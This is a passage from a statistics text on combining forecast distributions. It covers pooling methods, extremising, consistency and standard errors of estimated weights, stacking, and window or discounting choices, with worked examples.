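Centring would be harmful if disagreement between the forecasters were a good signal of how uncertain the outcome is. In the A + B example it is not a signal, because A − B is independent of the pool's error. The pool is wider on days when the forecasters disagree, but its mean is no less accurate then. Knüppel and Krüger prove that disagreement and the squared error are uncorrelated if the forecasts and outcome are jointly normal, the forecasts are unbiased and the weights are the best ones for the mean. With other weights or distributions, disagreement can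 carry some information.

Centring removes only half of the excess variance. Two other formulas have a similar effect:

- The logarithmic pool raises each density to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and rescales the product. Wallis (2011), in *Combining forecasts*, points out that normal components then give a normal combination, with a smaller variance than the linear pool. If the component variances are equal, it is the same as the centred pool.
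- Quantile averaging also leaves out the disagreement when the components are normal with equal variances. In Krüger's simulation with three equally accurate forecasters, the average variance is 4.17 for the linear pool and 3.5 for averaged quantiles, but the mean squared error is only 2.83.

The A + B example shows how much each correction is worth:

| Forecast | Average variance | Mean squared error | Expected log score |
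|---|---|---|---|
| One forecaster alone | 2 | 2 | 1.77 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.69 |
| Spread-adjusted pool, c = 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.65 |
| Centred pool | 2 | 1.5 | 1.64 |
| Centred pool, variance reduced to 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.62 |
| N(A + B, 1), using both observations | 1 | 1 | 1.42 |

Correcting the spread closes only about a quarter of the gap between the linear pool and the best possible forecast. The rest comes from the mean, which should be A + B instead of (A + B)/2. Regressing the outcome on the two point forecasts, with free weights, would correct this by giving each a weight of one.

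### Probabilities of events

The same loss of information occurs with yes-or-no events. Suppose the two forecasters each give a probability of 0.7 that Y will be above zero. Every linear pool of their forecasts also gives 0.7, but someone who knew both A and B would say 0.93, because the forecasters have separate pieces of evidence that point the same way.

Probability forecasts of an event are calibrated if the event happens on 70% of the occasions when the forecast is 0.7, and likewise for other probabilities. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove that a weighted average of distinct calibrated probabilities is never calibrated and is not decisive enough. To correct this, they transform the average into B(w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ), where B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. With α = β = 2, an average of 0.7 becomes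 0.78. Raising it to 0.93 requires α and β, if kept equal, to be between 6 and 7.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, work with log-odds instead, and need only one parameter:

log( p/(1 − p) ) = a · (1/k) Σᵢ log( pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) )

With a = 1 the formula averages the log-odds, and with a > 1 it pushes the result away from one half. Minimising the log score over past events gives the estimate of a. If two forecasts are both 0.7, their average log-odds are 0.85. A probability of 0.93 has log-odds of 2.6, so the right value of a in this case is about 3. Satopää and colleagues applied the method to forecasts from more than 1,300 experts, and argue that it is robust to overfitting because it has only one parameter.

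Moving an average probability towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, is called extremising. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) attributes its success to the different information that forecasters hold. If both forecasters had observed only A, a probability of 0.7 would already be right and a should be 1. The best value of a therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, so a value estimated from one group may not suit another.

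Pushing the combined probability away from one half can also be a mistake when the event is rare. Suppose the event happens 10% of the time, and two forecasters who know nothing else both say 0.1. With a = 2, the combined probability is 0.012. Adding an intercept to the log-odds formula fixes this by pushing the probability away from the base rate instead, but it adds a second parameter to estimate.

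### How much flexibility is worth fitting

Knüppel and Krüger compared the pools on US inflation from 1976 to 2018, with 170 quarterly outcomes. They combined a model based on a survey of professional forecasters with a purely statistical one, always with equal weights, and refitted the extra parameters as the record grew. These are average log scores:

| Combination | Extra parameters | 1 quarter ahead | 3 quarters | 5 quarters |
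|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0 | 1.391 | 1.534 | 1.669 |
| Centred | 0 | 1.396 | 1.521 | 1.656 |
| Spread-adjusted | 1 | 1.399 | 1.504 | 1.650 |
| Beta-transformed | 2 | 1.411 | 1.509 | 1.660 |
| Centred, then spread-adjusted | 1 | 1.406 | 1.495 | 1.641 |
| Centred, then beta-transformed | 2 | 1.418 | 1.502 | 1.655 |

The linear pool was best one quarter ahead, where the two models had similar means. At longer horizons, centring and then fitting c gave the lowest scores. The beta transformation scored worse than the spread adjustment in every comparison, despite its additional parameter. Most of these differences were small. The centred pool was significantly better than the linear pool at three and five quarters, but neither the spread-adjusted nor the beta-transformed pool differed significantly from the centred pool under the log score.

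Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, show that applying any such correction to a finished pool cannot improve the expected log score by more than the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the PIT's distribution from the uniform distribution. A pool with a nearly flat PIT histogram therefore usually has little to gain, so it is useful to check the linear pool's histogram before adding parameters. The histogram can still be flat when faults cancel over time, for example when the pool is too wide in some years and too narrow in others.

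Their applications fit this pattern. For monthly returns on nine currencies, the linear pools were mostly close to calibrated, and no correction improved the log score significantly. For quarterly US inflation, the pool tended to forecast too high. A two-parameter beta curve lowered the log score by 0.032, while a more flexible 13-parameter curve, fitted to at most 150 outcomes, raised it by 0.045. Neither change was statistically significant.

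Long records can support much more flexibility. Allen and colleagues, for example, fitted weighted order statistics to two years of hourly wind forecasts. Gneiting and Ranjan still consider the linear pool reasonable when data are scarce, because error in estimating the extra parameters can outweigh their benefit. For records of moderate length, one parameter for the spread is a sensible first addition. It achieved nearly all of the beta transformation's gain for the Seattle–Tacoma temperatures and did better than the beta transformation for inflation. The second beta parameter is more useful when the pool is also biased, because the spread parameter c cannot correct bias.

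## What the estimated weights converge to, and how fast

As the past sample grows, the estimated weights ŵ usually converge to the weights w* that minimise the expected loss. The typical distance between them shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of past outcomes. For the two point forecasts with error variances 1 and 2 and covariance 0.5, the limiting weight on the first is 0.75. After 50 independent outcomes, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.09.

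### Why the estimates converge

Let ℓₜ(w) be the loss at date t of the combined forecast with weights w. Define

average loss: L_T(w) = (1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ(w)

expected loss: L(w) = E[ℓₜ(w)]

The proof that ŵ, which minimises the average loss, converges to w* has four steps.

1. At any fixed w, the average loss converges to the expected loss. This is the law of large numbers. It holds if the forecasts and outcomes are stationary (their joint distribution is the same at every date), if dates far apart are nearly independent, and if the expected loss is finite.
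2. The convergence is uniform, meaning that the largest gap between L_T(w) and L(w) over all allowed weights tends to zero.
3. The expected loss has only one minimiser. If L is continuous and the set of allowed weights is compact (closed and bounded), every w further than δ from w* has an expected loss at least Δ above the minimum, for some Δ > 0 that depends on δ.
4. Once the largest gap in step 2 is below Δ/2, every such w satisfies

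L_T(w) > L(w) − Δ/2 ≥ L(w*) + Δ/2 > L_T(w*)

So w cannot minimise the average loss, and ŵ must lie within δ of w*. Since δ can be as small as we like, ŵ converges to w*.

The average loss can converge to the expected loss at every fixed weight w without its minimiser converging to w*, the weight that minimises the expected loss. For example, the average loss over T observations might track the expected loss closely except for a very narrow dip at w = 1/T, deep enough to contain the minimum. As T grows, the dip moves towards zero and eventually past any fixed w, so the average loss converges at that w. But the minimiser stays in the dip and therefore converges to zero, even if w* is not zero.

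The standard way to rule this out is to assume that the loss is continuous in w and that, for all w, |ℓₜ(w)| is below a single random variable with finite expectation. We can then divide the allowed weights into small pieces within which the loss varies little on average, and apply step 1 to one point in each piece. With squared error and weights between 0 and 1, the combined error never exceeds the larger component error in absolute value, so finite error variances are enough.

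Convexity makes it easier to get from pointwise to uniform convergence. Between two neighbouring grid points, a convex function lies below the line joining its values there and above the extensions of the corresponding lines on either side. Its values on a fine grid therefore almost determine it, and it cannot dip sharply between grid points. Brunel (2025), in *Asymptotics of constrained M-estimation under convexity*, uses a theorem of Rockafellar that if convex functions on an open set converge at each point of a dense subset, they converge uniformly on every compact subset. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) derives consistency from convergence in probability at each point, without a separate bound on the loss.

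Squared error and kernel scores are quadratic in the weights and are defined even for weights outside the allowed range, so this argument also covers the edge of the range. The log score of a linear pool can become infinite at the edge, so that case needs more care.

Convexity also removes the need for a bounded set of weights, which matters for regressions with free weights. If the average loss is higher at every point at distance δ from w* than at w* itself, it must be higher still farther out in each direction, so only the points at distance δ need to be compared with w*.

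For the two point forecasts, L(w) = 0.875 + 2(w − 0.75)², so the expected loss at 0.65 and 0.85 is 0.02 above its minimum at 0.75. The estimate lies between 0.65 and 0.85 whenever the average loss is within 0.01 of the expected loss at all three weights. With normal errors, it takes about 15,000 outcomes just to reduce the standard error of the average loss to 0.01, but 44 are enough for a standard error of 0.1 in ŵ. The proof overstates the number needed because it doesn't account for how similar the errors in the average loss are at neighbouring weights. Only the differences between these errors affect where the minimum is.

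### Zero densities and near-duplicates

Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and 99% fall in the lower half. Forecast A is uniform from 0 to 1. Forecast B has density 2 in the lower half and zero in the upper half. With weight v on B, the pooled density is 1 + v in the lower half and 1 − v in the upper half. If s is the share of past outcomes in the lower half, the weight that minimises the log score is 2s − 1, or zero if s is below one half. This weight converges to 0.98.

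The estimate is consistent, but it can be very poor before it converges. There is a 61% chance that none of the first 50 outcomes falls in the upper half, in which case B gets all the weight and the expected loss of the fitted pool is infinite.

Uniform convergence fails here, because the average loss at v = 1 is finite until the first outcome in the upper half and infinite from then on. Bücher, Segers and Staud (2025), in *Consistency of M-estimators for non-identically distributed data*, show that consistency needs only two one-sided conditions, an idea they trace to Wald in 1949. The average loss at w* must not stay above its expectation, and the average of the lowest losses around any other w must not stay below its expectation. An infinite loss at a bad weight violates neither condition.

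If every component gives zero density to an outcome that can happen, every choice of weights has infinite expected loss under the log score, so the estimated weights have no optimum to converge to. Adding one very wide component solves this. So does using the CRPS, which stays finite for any forecast with a finite mean.

Nearly identical forecasts weaken step 3 instead. If two forecasts each have error variance 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.99, the expected loss is 0.995 + 0.02(w − 0.5)². Giving either forecast all the weight raises the loss by only 0.005. The limiting weight is still one half, but estimating it accurately takes a very long record.

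### A changing environment

Suppose the two point forecasts swap error variances halfway through the record. The best weight on the first forecast is 0.75 before the change and 0.25 after it. Each forecast's error variance averages 1.5 over the whole record, so the estimated weight converges to 0.5. This weight gives an expected loss of 1.0 in either period, compared with 0.875 for the best weight in that period.

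If the forecasters instead keep swapping, and each period lasts twice as long as the one before, the estimate keeps moving between about 0.42 and 0.58 without converging.

The results of Bücher and colleagues distinguish these two cases. They allow the distribution of the data to differ between dates, provided that the average of those distributions converges as the record grows. It does so with a single swap at the midpoint, but not with ever-longer alternating periods. Their other main conditions are:

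- the data at different dates are independent;
- the set of parameters is compact;
- the expected loss under the limiting average distribution is finite at its minimum and has only one minimiser;
- the losses do not have excessively heavy tails.

The last condition depends on the kind of convergence. For convergence in probability, where the chance of a large error shrinks to zero, the losses need only be uniformly integrable, so that rare, very large values contribute little to the expectation of any loss. For almost sure convergence, where the estimates from a growing sample converge with probability one, the theorem requires a single random variable with finite variance whose tails bound those of all the losses. When the model is correct and the loss is the CRPS, the first condition holds if the distributions in the model have uniformly bounded moments of an order slightly above one, and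 the second holds if the order is slightly above two.

Independence is a serious restriction, since most economic and weather records are dependent over time. *Asymptotics for minimisers of convex processes* (2011) uses convexity to also cover observations with different distributions, but still assumes they are independent. *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts* (Zischke, Martin and colleagues, 2022) assumes the uniform convergence of step 2 directly. This allows for dependent data but leaves the user to argue that the average loss converges.

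Even where these theorems apply, the limit is the best set of weights for average past conditions. It is useful for the next forecast only if the future resembles that average.

### One limit or several

If some weights make the combined forecast equal to the true distribution at every date, those weights minimise the expected loss under every strictly proper score. If no other weights give the same combined forecast, the estimated weights have the same limit under all such scores. Waghmare and Ziegel therefore describe propriety as the population counterpart of consistency.

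If the combination formula is misspecified, each score has its own limiting weights. Consider two forecasters who issue the same probabilities for three kinds of weather every day:

| | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Forecaster B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| True probabilities | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Best pool under the Brier score, weight 0.95 on A | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
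| Best pool under the log score, weight 0.69 on A | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

No weight reproduces the true probabilities. The Brier score, summed over the three categories, measures squared differences, and A's probability of snow is only 0.09 too low. The log score is sensitive to ratios, and A's probability of snow is a tenth of the true value, so minimising the log score gives B much more weight. More data would not bring the two estimated weights closer together, because they are already the large-sample limits.

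If the true probabilities were instead 0.45, 0.445 and 0.105, halfway between the two forecasters' probabilities, both scores would give a weight of 0.5.

A linear pool is usually misspecified. In a simulation by Zischke and colleagues, the outcome depends on its previous value, and its variance depends on the previous shock. One component model has the right kind of mean but a constant variance, while the other has a constant mean and a changing variance. The true distribution for the next date is normal, apart from some truncation of extreme values. The pool remains misspecified however much data is available, because it is normal only if one model gets all the weight, and then it lacks either the changing mean or the changing variance.

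Econometricians often call the limiting weights of a misspecified formula "pseudo-true". The term can mislead, since the weights depend on the scoring rule as well as the truth. Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020) stress in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* that under misspecification the score should reward the kind of accuracy that matters for the problem, because no score will recover the true model.

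### How large the error is

Take a single free weight, and suppose that w* lies strictly inside the allowed range. The slope of the average loss is then zero at ŵ once the record is long enough. Approximating the slope near w* by a straight line gives

0 = L_T′(ŵ) ≈ L_T′(w*) + L_T″(w*)(ŵ − w*)

and therefore

ŵ − w* ≈ −L_T′(w*) / L_T″(w*)

The denominator converges to H, the expected second derivative of the loss. The numerator is an average of the slopes ℓₜ′(w*), whose expectation is zero because w* minimises the expected loss. If the slopes at different dates are uncorrelated and have variance J, this average has variance J/T, and the central limit theorem makes it approximately normal. Dividing by H gives

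√T(ŵ − w*) → N(0, H⁻¹JH⁻¹)

The estimated weight varies more when J is large, because individual outcomes shift it strongly in different directions, and less when H is large, because the loss rises steeply away from its minimum.

The same formula holds for several weights. We write the last weight as one minus the others, so that H becomes the matrix of expected second derivatives with respect to the remaining weights:

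Hₐ_b = E[ ∂²ℓ / ∂wₐ∂w_b ] and Jₐ_b = E[ (∂ℓ/∂wₐ)(∂ℓ/∂w_b) ]

with both matrices evaluated at w*. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives these entries for scoring rules when the model is correct, and *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) extends the result to models that do not contain the truth. The formula treats the component forecasts as given. If someone estimated the component models from the same data, J usually needs an extra term.

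For two point forecasts under squared error, let e be the combined error at w* and let d = e₁ − e₂ be the difference between the component errors. Then

ℓ′(w*) = 2ed, ℓ″(w*) = 2d²

In the example, d has variance 2, so H = 4. At the best weight, e and d are uncorrelated. If they are also jointly normal, E[e²d²] = 0.875 × 2 = 1.75, so J = 7. The variance of ŵ is therefore

7 / (4² T) = 0.875 / (2T)

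| Independent outcomes | Standard error of ŵ | Range that holds ŵ about 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.34 to 1.16 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.57 to 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.66 to 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.71 to 0.79 |

The standard error depends on the size of the combined error relative to the disagreement between the forecasts. If the covariance rises from 0.5 to 1.2, the variance of d falls from 2 to 0.6, and the standard error after 50 outcomes rises to 0.18. For the near-identical pair with correlation 0.99, the standard error is about 1.0. If the weights were restricted to between 0 and 1, the estimate for that pair would be exactly 0 or 1 in about 62% of records.

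Heavy tails can also increase the standard error. If the errors follow a joint t distribution with six degrees of freedom and the same variances and covariance, large combined errors tend to occur on the same dates as large disagreements. This doubles E[e²d²] and raises the standard error after 50 outcomes from 0.09 to 0.13. A standard error that assumes normal errors would be too small.

### Why the log score is efficient only if the formula is right

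Let p be the combined density. The second derivative of −log p with respect to a weight is

(p′/p)² − p″/p

If p is the true density, the expectation of p″/p is the integral of p″ over all outcomes, which is zero because the density integrates to one whatever the weight. Only the expected squared slope remains, so H = J, and the variance of the estimate simplifies to H⁻¹/T. The common value of H and J is the Fisher information. Under standard conditions, no other well-behaved estimator of the weight has a lower limiting variance. For other scores, H and J generally differ, as *Minimum scoring rule inference* points out.

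When the true weather probabilities are halfway between the two forecasters' probabilities, the standard error of the estimated weight after 100 days is 0.13 under the log score and 0.15 under the Brier score. Reaching the same precision with the Brier score would take about 35% more days.

This advantage depends on both scores estimating the same weight. With the original true probabilities, the estimated weight converges to 0.69 under the log score and 0.95 under the Brier score. Someone whose losses follow the Brier score therefore gains little from a precise estimate of 0.69.

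For a linear pool, H = J holds even under misspecification if the outcomes are independent and w* is inside the allowed range. This is because the pooled density is linear in the weights, so p″ = 0. The equality makes the standard error easy to calculate, but it does not make the log score efficient when the pool is wrong. In the example with ten outcomes and a fitted weight of 0.767 on model A, the second derivative of the average loss was 1.24. The standard error is therefore about 1/√12.4 = 0.28, so ten outcomes are too few to estimate the best weight precisely.

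### Overlapping forecasts

Suppose a forecaster predicts growth over the next four quarters and issues a new forecast every quarter. Successive outcomes share three of their four quarters, so their errors are correlated, and so in general are the slopes ℓₜ′(w*). J must then include the covariances between dates:

J = Var(ℓₜ′) + 2 Σⱼ Cov(ℓₜ′, ℓₜ₊ⱼ′), with j running from 1 to 3

Zischke and colleagues define J as the limiting variance of √T times the average slope, so J already includes these covariances, and H does not change. They note that their results extend to forecasts several steps ahead.

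If each component error is the sum of four independent, normal quarterly shocks, errors one, two and three quarters apart have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The slope is a product of two such series, e and d, so its correlations are the squares of these numbers, which are 0.56, 0.25 and 0.06. They sum to 0.875, so J is 1 + 2 × 0.875 = 2.75 times as large as it would be without overlap.

In the two-forecast example, the standard error after 50 overlapping outcomes is therefore 0.15 instead of 0.09, about the same as after 18 independent ones. Keeping only every fourth forecast would avoid the overlap, but it would leave 12 or 13 outcomes and raise the standard error to about 0.19, so it is better to keep all the forecasts and correct J.

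### Limiting weights at zero

The normal approximation assumes that ŵ can miss w* in either direction. If the limiting weight on a component is zero and negative weights are not allowed, it can miss only upwards. For two forecasts under squared error, the constrained estimate is the unconstrained one, moved to the nearest end of the range if it falls outside. Here are three cases with error variances of 1 and 2, normal errors and 50 independent outcomes:

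| Covariance | Best unconstrained weight on forecast 1 | Standard error without the constraint | Share of records in which the constrained estimate is exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.4% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 1.33 | 0.18 | 97% |

In the middle case, the limiting weight on forecast 2 is zero. The estimated weight is exactly zero in half of all records and positive in the rest. It averages about 0.06, and this bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. When the covariance is 1.2, the best unconstrained weight is well outside the allowed range, and the constrained estimate soon stops varying.

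With more components, setting one weight to zero shifts the others, so their distributions are not normal either. For a quadratic loss, the constrained estimate is the allowed point closest to the unconstrained one, where H defines the distance. Brunel shows that, for convex losses in general, the limiting distribution depends on both the loss and the shape of the boundary. Frazier and colleagues prove that the error in the weights still shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T when some limiting weights are zero.

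In practice, nobody knows in advance which case applies. Canen and Song (2025), in *Simple Inference on a Simplex-Valued Weight*, construct a confidence set without using the distribution of ŵ. For each candidate set of weights, they test whether the estimated slopes of the loss are compatible with a minimum there. The confidence set contains all the candidates that pass.

With two forecasts, a candidate weight strictly between 0 and 1 passes at the 95% level if the slope of the average loss at that weight is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. A candidate of exactly 1 fails only if the slope is significantly positive, because a negative slope means the loss would fall further only at weights above 1, which are not allowed. If 50 outcomes reproduced the true variances and covariance of 0.5 exactly, the confidence set would run from 0.55 to 0.95. The usual normal interval would be nearly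 the same, at 0.57 to 0.93.

With more components, the critical value comes from a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom depend on the data, and requires no simulation. Canen and Song prove that the coverage is right in large samples whether or not the limiting weights are at the boundary. The method also works when H is not invertible, which happens when the best weights are not unique.

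### Different weights, same loss

In the two-forecast example, the best combination is 0.75f₁ + 0.25f₂. If a third forecaster publishes the average of the first two forecasts, the weights (0.75, 0.25, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both produce this combination, as does any mixture of the two sets. Either the second or the third forecaster can therefore appear useless, depending on which set we choose, and more data cannot help us choose between them.

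Step 3 of the proof then fails, and ŵ may keep moving among the best weights for ever. What still converges to zero is the distance between ŵ and the set of best weights, which is how Brunel states the problem. The expected loss at the fitted weights also converges to the minimum. If the largest gap between the average and the expected loss is ε, then for any best weights w*

L(ŵ) ≤ L_T(ŵ) + ε ≤ L_T(w*) + ε ≤ L(w*) + 2ε

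This argument uses only the uniform convergence in step 2, so the weights don't have to be unique for the combination to forecast well. They do have to be unique to rank the forecasters, and anyone who wants such a ranking should first check whether a quite different set of weights has almost the same average loss.

When the loss is convex in the weights, either one set of weights is best or infinitely many are, because every mixture of two best sets is also best. Fitting the component models and the weights together can produce several separate minima. For example, if a pool contains two models of the same type, swapping their parameters and their weights leaves the pool unchanged, so there are at least two minima. Frazier and colleagues allow for a finite number of such minima, since all of them achieve the same expected loss.

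## Which past forecasts to fit on: held-out samples, window length and joint estimation

When a model has been fitted to an outcome, its fitted value for that outcome partly reflects the outcome itself. More flexible models benefit more from this. Estimating the combination weights on fitted values as if they were real forecasts therefore gives too much weight to the most flexible component.

### Why the most flexible model gets too much weight

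Suppose an outcome varies around a constant mean with variance 1, and we have 40 past values. Model A estimates the mean and nothing else. Model B is a regression that also includes ten irrelevant predictors, so it has 11 parameters. With both models fitted by least squares, the expected mean squared errors are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| On the 40 outcomes used for fitting | 0.975 | 0.725 |
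| On 40 new outcomes with the same predictor values | 1.025 | 1.275 |

Each parameter lowers the error by 1/40 on the old outcomes and raises it by 1/40 on new ones.

Fitting the combination weight to the same 40 outcomes always gives B all the weight. Least squares makes B's residuals uncorrelated with anything B could have predicted, and that includes the difference between the two models' fitted values. With weight w on A, the total squared error is therefore

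Σ (y − f_B)² + w² Σ (f_A − f_B)²

which is smallest at w = 0. But the best weight on A for new outcomes is one.

B would also get all the weight if its predictors were useful, even when equal weights would forecast better. Suppose the predictors account for an extra 0.25 of the outcome's variance. Each model alone then has an expected squared error of 1.275 on new outcomes, and equal weights reduce it to 1.15.

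### Forecasts made before the outcome

The cleanest remedy is to use forecasts that people or institutions published in real time, such as those in a survey of professional forecasters. If there are none, we can refit every component model at each date t, using only the data up to t, and store its forecast for t + 1. Geweke and Amisano did this for each of their 7,324 trading days.

Hindsight can still enter a re-run through revised data and through the choice of models. Statistical offices keep revising figures such as output for years, so a re-run should use the numbers that were available at the date of each forecast. The choice of models is harder to correct for. Someone who designs a model today knows about the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, and may have included a variable because of them.

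A re-run can also give flexible models too little weight, because its early forecasts come from models estimated on short samples. If B's predictors are useful, as in the second case above, B's best weight is 0.5 when the models are estimated on 40 outcomes and 0.83 when they are estimated on 200. A weight fitted to the early forecasts would then be too low for the current version of B.

### Leave-one-out stacking

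Stacking avoids this problem by holding out one outcome at a time. Wolpert and Breiman developed it for point forecasts in the 1990s. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended it to whole distributions and any proper scoring rule. Let Fⱼ,₋ᵢ be the distribution that model j gives for outcome i after learning from all the other outcomes. The weights are

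ŵ = argmin over w of Σᵢ S( w₁F₁,₋ᵢ + … + wₖFₖ,₋ᵢ , yᵢ )

Fitting the weights on leave-one-out forecasts uses the usual estimator with different inputs. Leaving observation i out ensures that it has no influence on its own predictive distribution (*On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking*, 2024).

In the example with 40 outcomes, if every outcome has the same influence on B's fit, the squared leave-one-out errors average 1.03 for A and 1.38 for B. Applied to these averages and the average product of the two forecasts' errors, the Bates–Granger formula gives A a weight of exactly one. If B's predictors are useful, it gives A a weight of 0.57, close to the ideal 0.5.

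Refitting every model once per outcome can be slow, especially for Bayesian models that take hours to fit. Yao and colleagues avoid the refits by importance sampling. A Bayesian fit produces many draws of the parameters, and draws that give yᵢ a high density are over-represented because the fit included yᵢ. Weighting each draw by the inverse of the density it gives to yᵢ corrects this, provided the outcomes are independent given the parameters. For example, suppose two draws give yᵢ densities of 0.1 and 0.4. The inverses are 10 and 2.5, which become weights of 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to sum to one. The leave-one-out density is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16, instead of the plain average of 0.25. A few draws can get very large weights, so the method replaces the largest weights with smoothed values from a fitted Pareto distribution.

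After comparing stacking with Bayesian model averaging and several other methods, Yao and colleagues recommend stacking whole distributions. When that takes too much computation, they suggest an approximation that weights each model by its own leave-one-out score. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) proves that leave-one-out cross-validation is asymptotically optimal under a variety of losses. In the paper's two examples, unconstrained weights gave the lowest prediction error, contrary to most of the evidence from economic forecasts.

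Fitting weights on held-out outcomes does not correct a combination formula that has the wrong form. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, gives the example of an outcome that is the sum of two quantities, each described by one model. No weighted average of the two models' distributions can reproduce the distribution of the sum.

In a time series, leaving out one date still lets the models learn from later dates, and filling a gap is easier than forecasting. Suppose each value equals the previous one plus independent noise with variance 1. Estimating a missing value by the average of its two neighbours gives an error variance of 0.5, while the best forecast from past values alone has an error variance of 1. Leave-one-out errors could therefore favour a model that interpolates well but forecasts badly. When the order of the data matters,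 it is safer to re-run the past, making each forecast only from earlier data.

### How many held-out outcomes the weights need

Held-out outcomes are often scarce, because separate parts of the data are also needed to fit the component models and to evaluate the combination. Vasnev and Pauwels recommend estimating the weights on a separate sample of at least 36 outcomes, or three years of monthly data. They are concerned that log-score weights fitted on short samples tend to be exactly zero or one, as they were for the first 41 interest-rate decisions in their application.

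They simulated how quickly this tendency fades. In one experiment, two models gave similar densities, and model 1's relative advantage varied around zero with a standard deviation of 15%. After 36 outcomes, both models had positive weight in only about 30% of the simulated records, and it took more than 200 outcomes for that share to reach half. When a model's good periods tended to follow one another, it took almost 500.

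This experiment makes short samples look worse than they are. An average relative advantage of zero is exactly the point at which model 1's limiting weight becomes zero. In half of all records, however long, its average advantage will be negative, so model 2 will get all the weight. The share of records with two positive weights therefore cannot settle above one half.

In other experiments, two models each described part of the process. When the true process switched between them every five periods, one model got all the weight in about 10% of records after 24 outcomes, but in almost none after 36. When the switches came at random times, one model got all the weight in about 20% of records after 24 outcomes. So 36 outcomes may be enough for models that clearly complement each other but far too few for near-duplicates, although a wrong weight on a near-duplicate does little harm.

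When the record is short, the estimated weights are also slow to recover from a model's bad start. Suppose one model's density was 10% lower than the other's on each of ten dates. It would then get no weight unless its density on the eleventh date was more than twice the other's. Vasnev and Pauwels consider this unrealistic for closely competing models.

### Expanding and rolling windows

As new outcomes arrive, an expanding window keeps all the old ones, while a rolling window drops the oldest. Dropping data makes the weights noisier but lets them adapt when the relative quality of the forecasts changes.

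When two point forecasts are combined, noise in the estimated weight adds variance to the combination. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives this added variance as the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts. With error variances of 1 and 2 and a covariance of 0.5, it is about 0.875/n for a window of n outcomes.

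Now suppose the two forecasts swapped error variances 25 outcomes ago, so the best weight on the first fell from 0.75 to 0.25. These are the expected squared errors of the next combined forecast, for normal and independent errors:

| Outcomes used for the weights | No change | Swap 25 outcomes ago |
|---|---|---|
| Latest 25 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Latest 50 | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| All 100 | 0.88 | 1.17 |
| None (equal weights) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

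Fitting on only the latest 25 outcomes worsens the score by 0.03 if nothing has changed and improves it by 0.26 if the swap has happened. Weights fitted on a window that includes much data from before the swap do worse than equal weights.

A short window is much less attractive when there are more forecasts to combine. Under squared error, estimating weights for k forecasts from n outcomes raises the expected loss by a fraction of roughly (k − 1)/n. With 11 forecasts, the increase is about 10% for a window of 100 outcomes but at least 40% for a window of 25. Few changes in the forecasts' relative accuracy are large enough to justify such an increase.

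### Discounting old outcomes

A rolling window gives an outcome full weight until the day it drops out. Discounting reduces its influence gradually, by minimising

Σ αᵀ⁻ᵗ ℓₜ(w), with t running from 1 to T and α slightly below one

With a discount factor of α = 0.98, an outcome from 34 periods ago counts half as much as the latest. In a long record, the estimated combination weights are about as noisy as those from a rolling window of (1 + α)/(1 − α) = 99 outcomes, and the data have the same average age of 49 periods. Discounting therefore gives a similar trade-off between noise and the age of the data, but avoids the jumps that occur when an unusual outcome leaves a rolling window.

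In *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization Using a Gibbs Posterior*, Wadsworth and Niemi use α = 0.98 with the CRPS to combine one-week-ahead forecasts of US flu hospitalisations from 11 teams. The forecasts came from a contest run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They averaged over many sets of weights, giving more influence to those with a lower discounted loss, instead of taking the single best set. In the 2023–24 season, their combination had a lower CRPS than equal weights in all 53 locations and the lowest CRPS of the four methods compared in 28 of 29 weeks.

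The result is impressive but comes from a single season, and the locations are not independent tests because flu spreads across the whole country. Discounting probably contributed little, because with α = 0.98 the oldest week still counted almost 60% as much as the latest at the end of the season. Averaging over sets of weights may have mattered more, since it keeps the averaged weights away from zero and one.

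### Updating the weights after each outcome

Online updating adjusts the current weights when an outcome arrives, without going back over the record. A common rule for densities is

wⱼ ← wⱼᵅ fⱼ(y) / Σₖ wₖᵅ fₖ(y)

With α = 1, this is Bayesian model averaging. A smaller α, known as a forgetting factor, discounts earlier evidence by pulling the weights towards equality before each update.

How much forgetting matters depends on the typical difference in loss between the models. In the earlier example with ten outcomes, model A's average log score was 0.392 lower than model B's. If that difference persists, the log odds on A will fluctuate around 0.392/(1 − α), which gives A a weight of practically 1 for α = 0.98, 0.98 for α = 0.9 and 0.79 for α = 0.7. Forgetting therefore has to be very fast to prevent nearly all the weight from going to one model.

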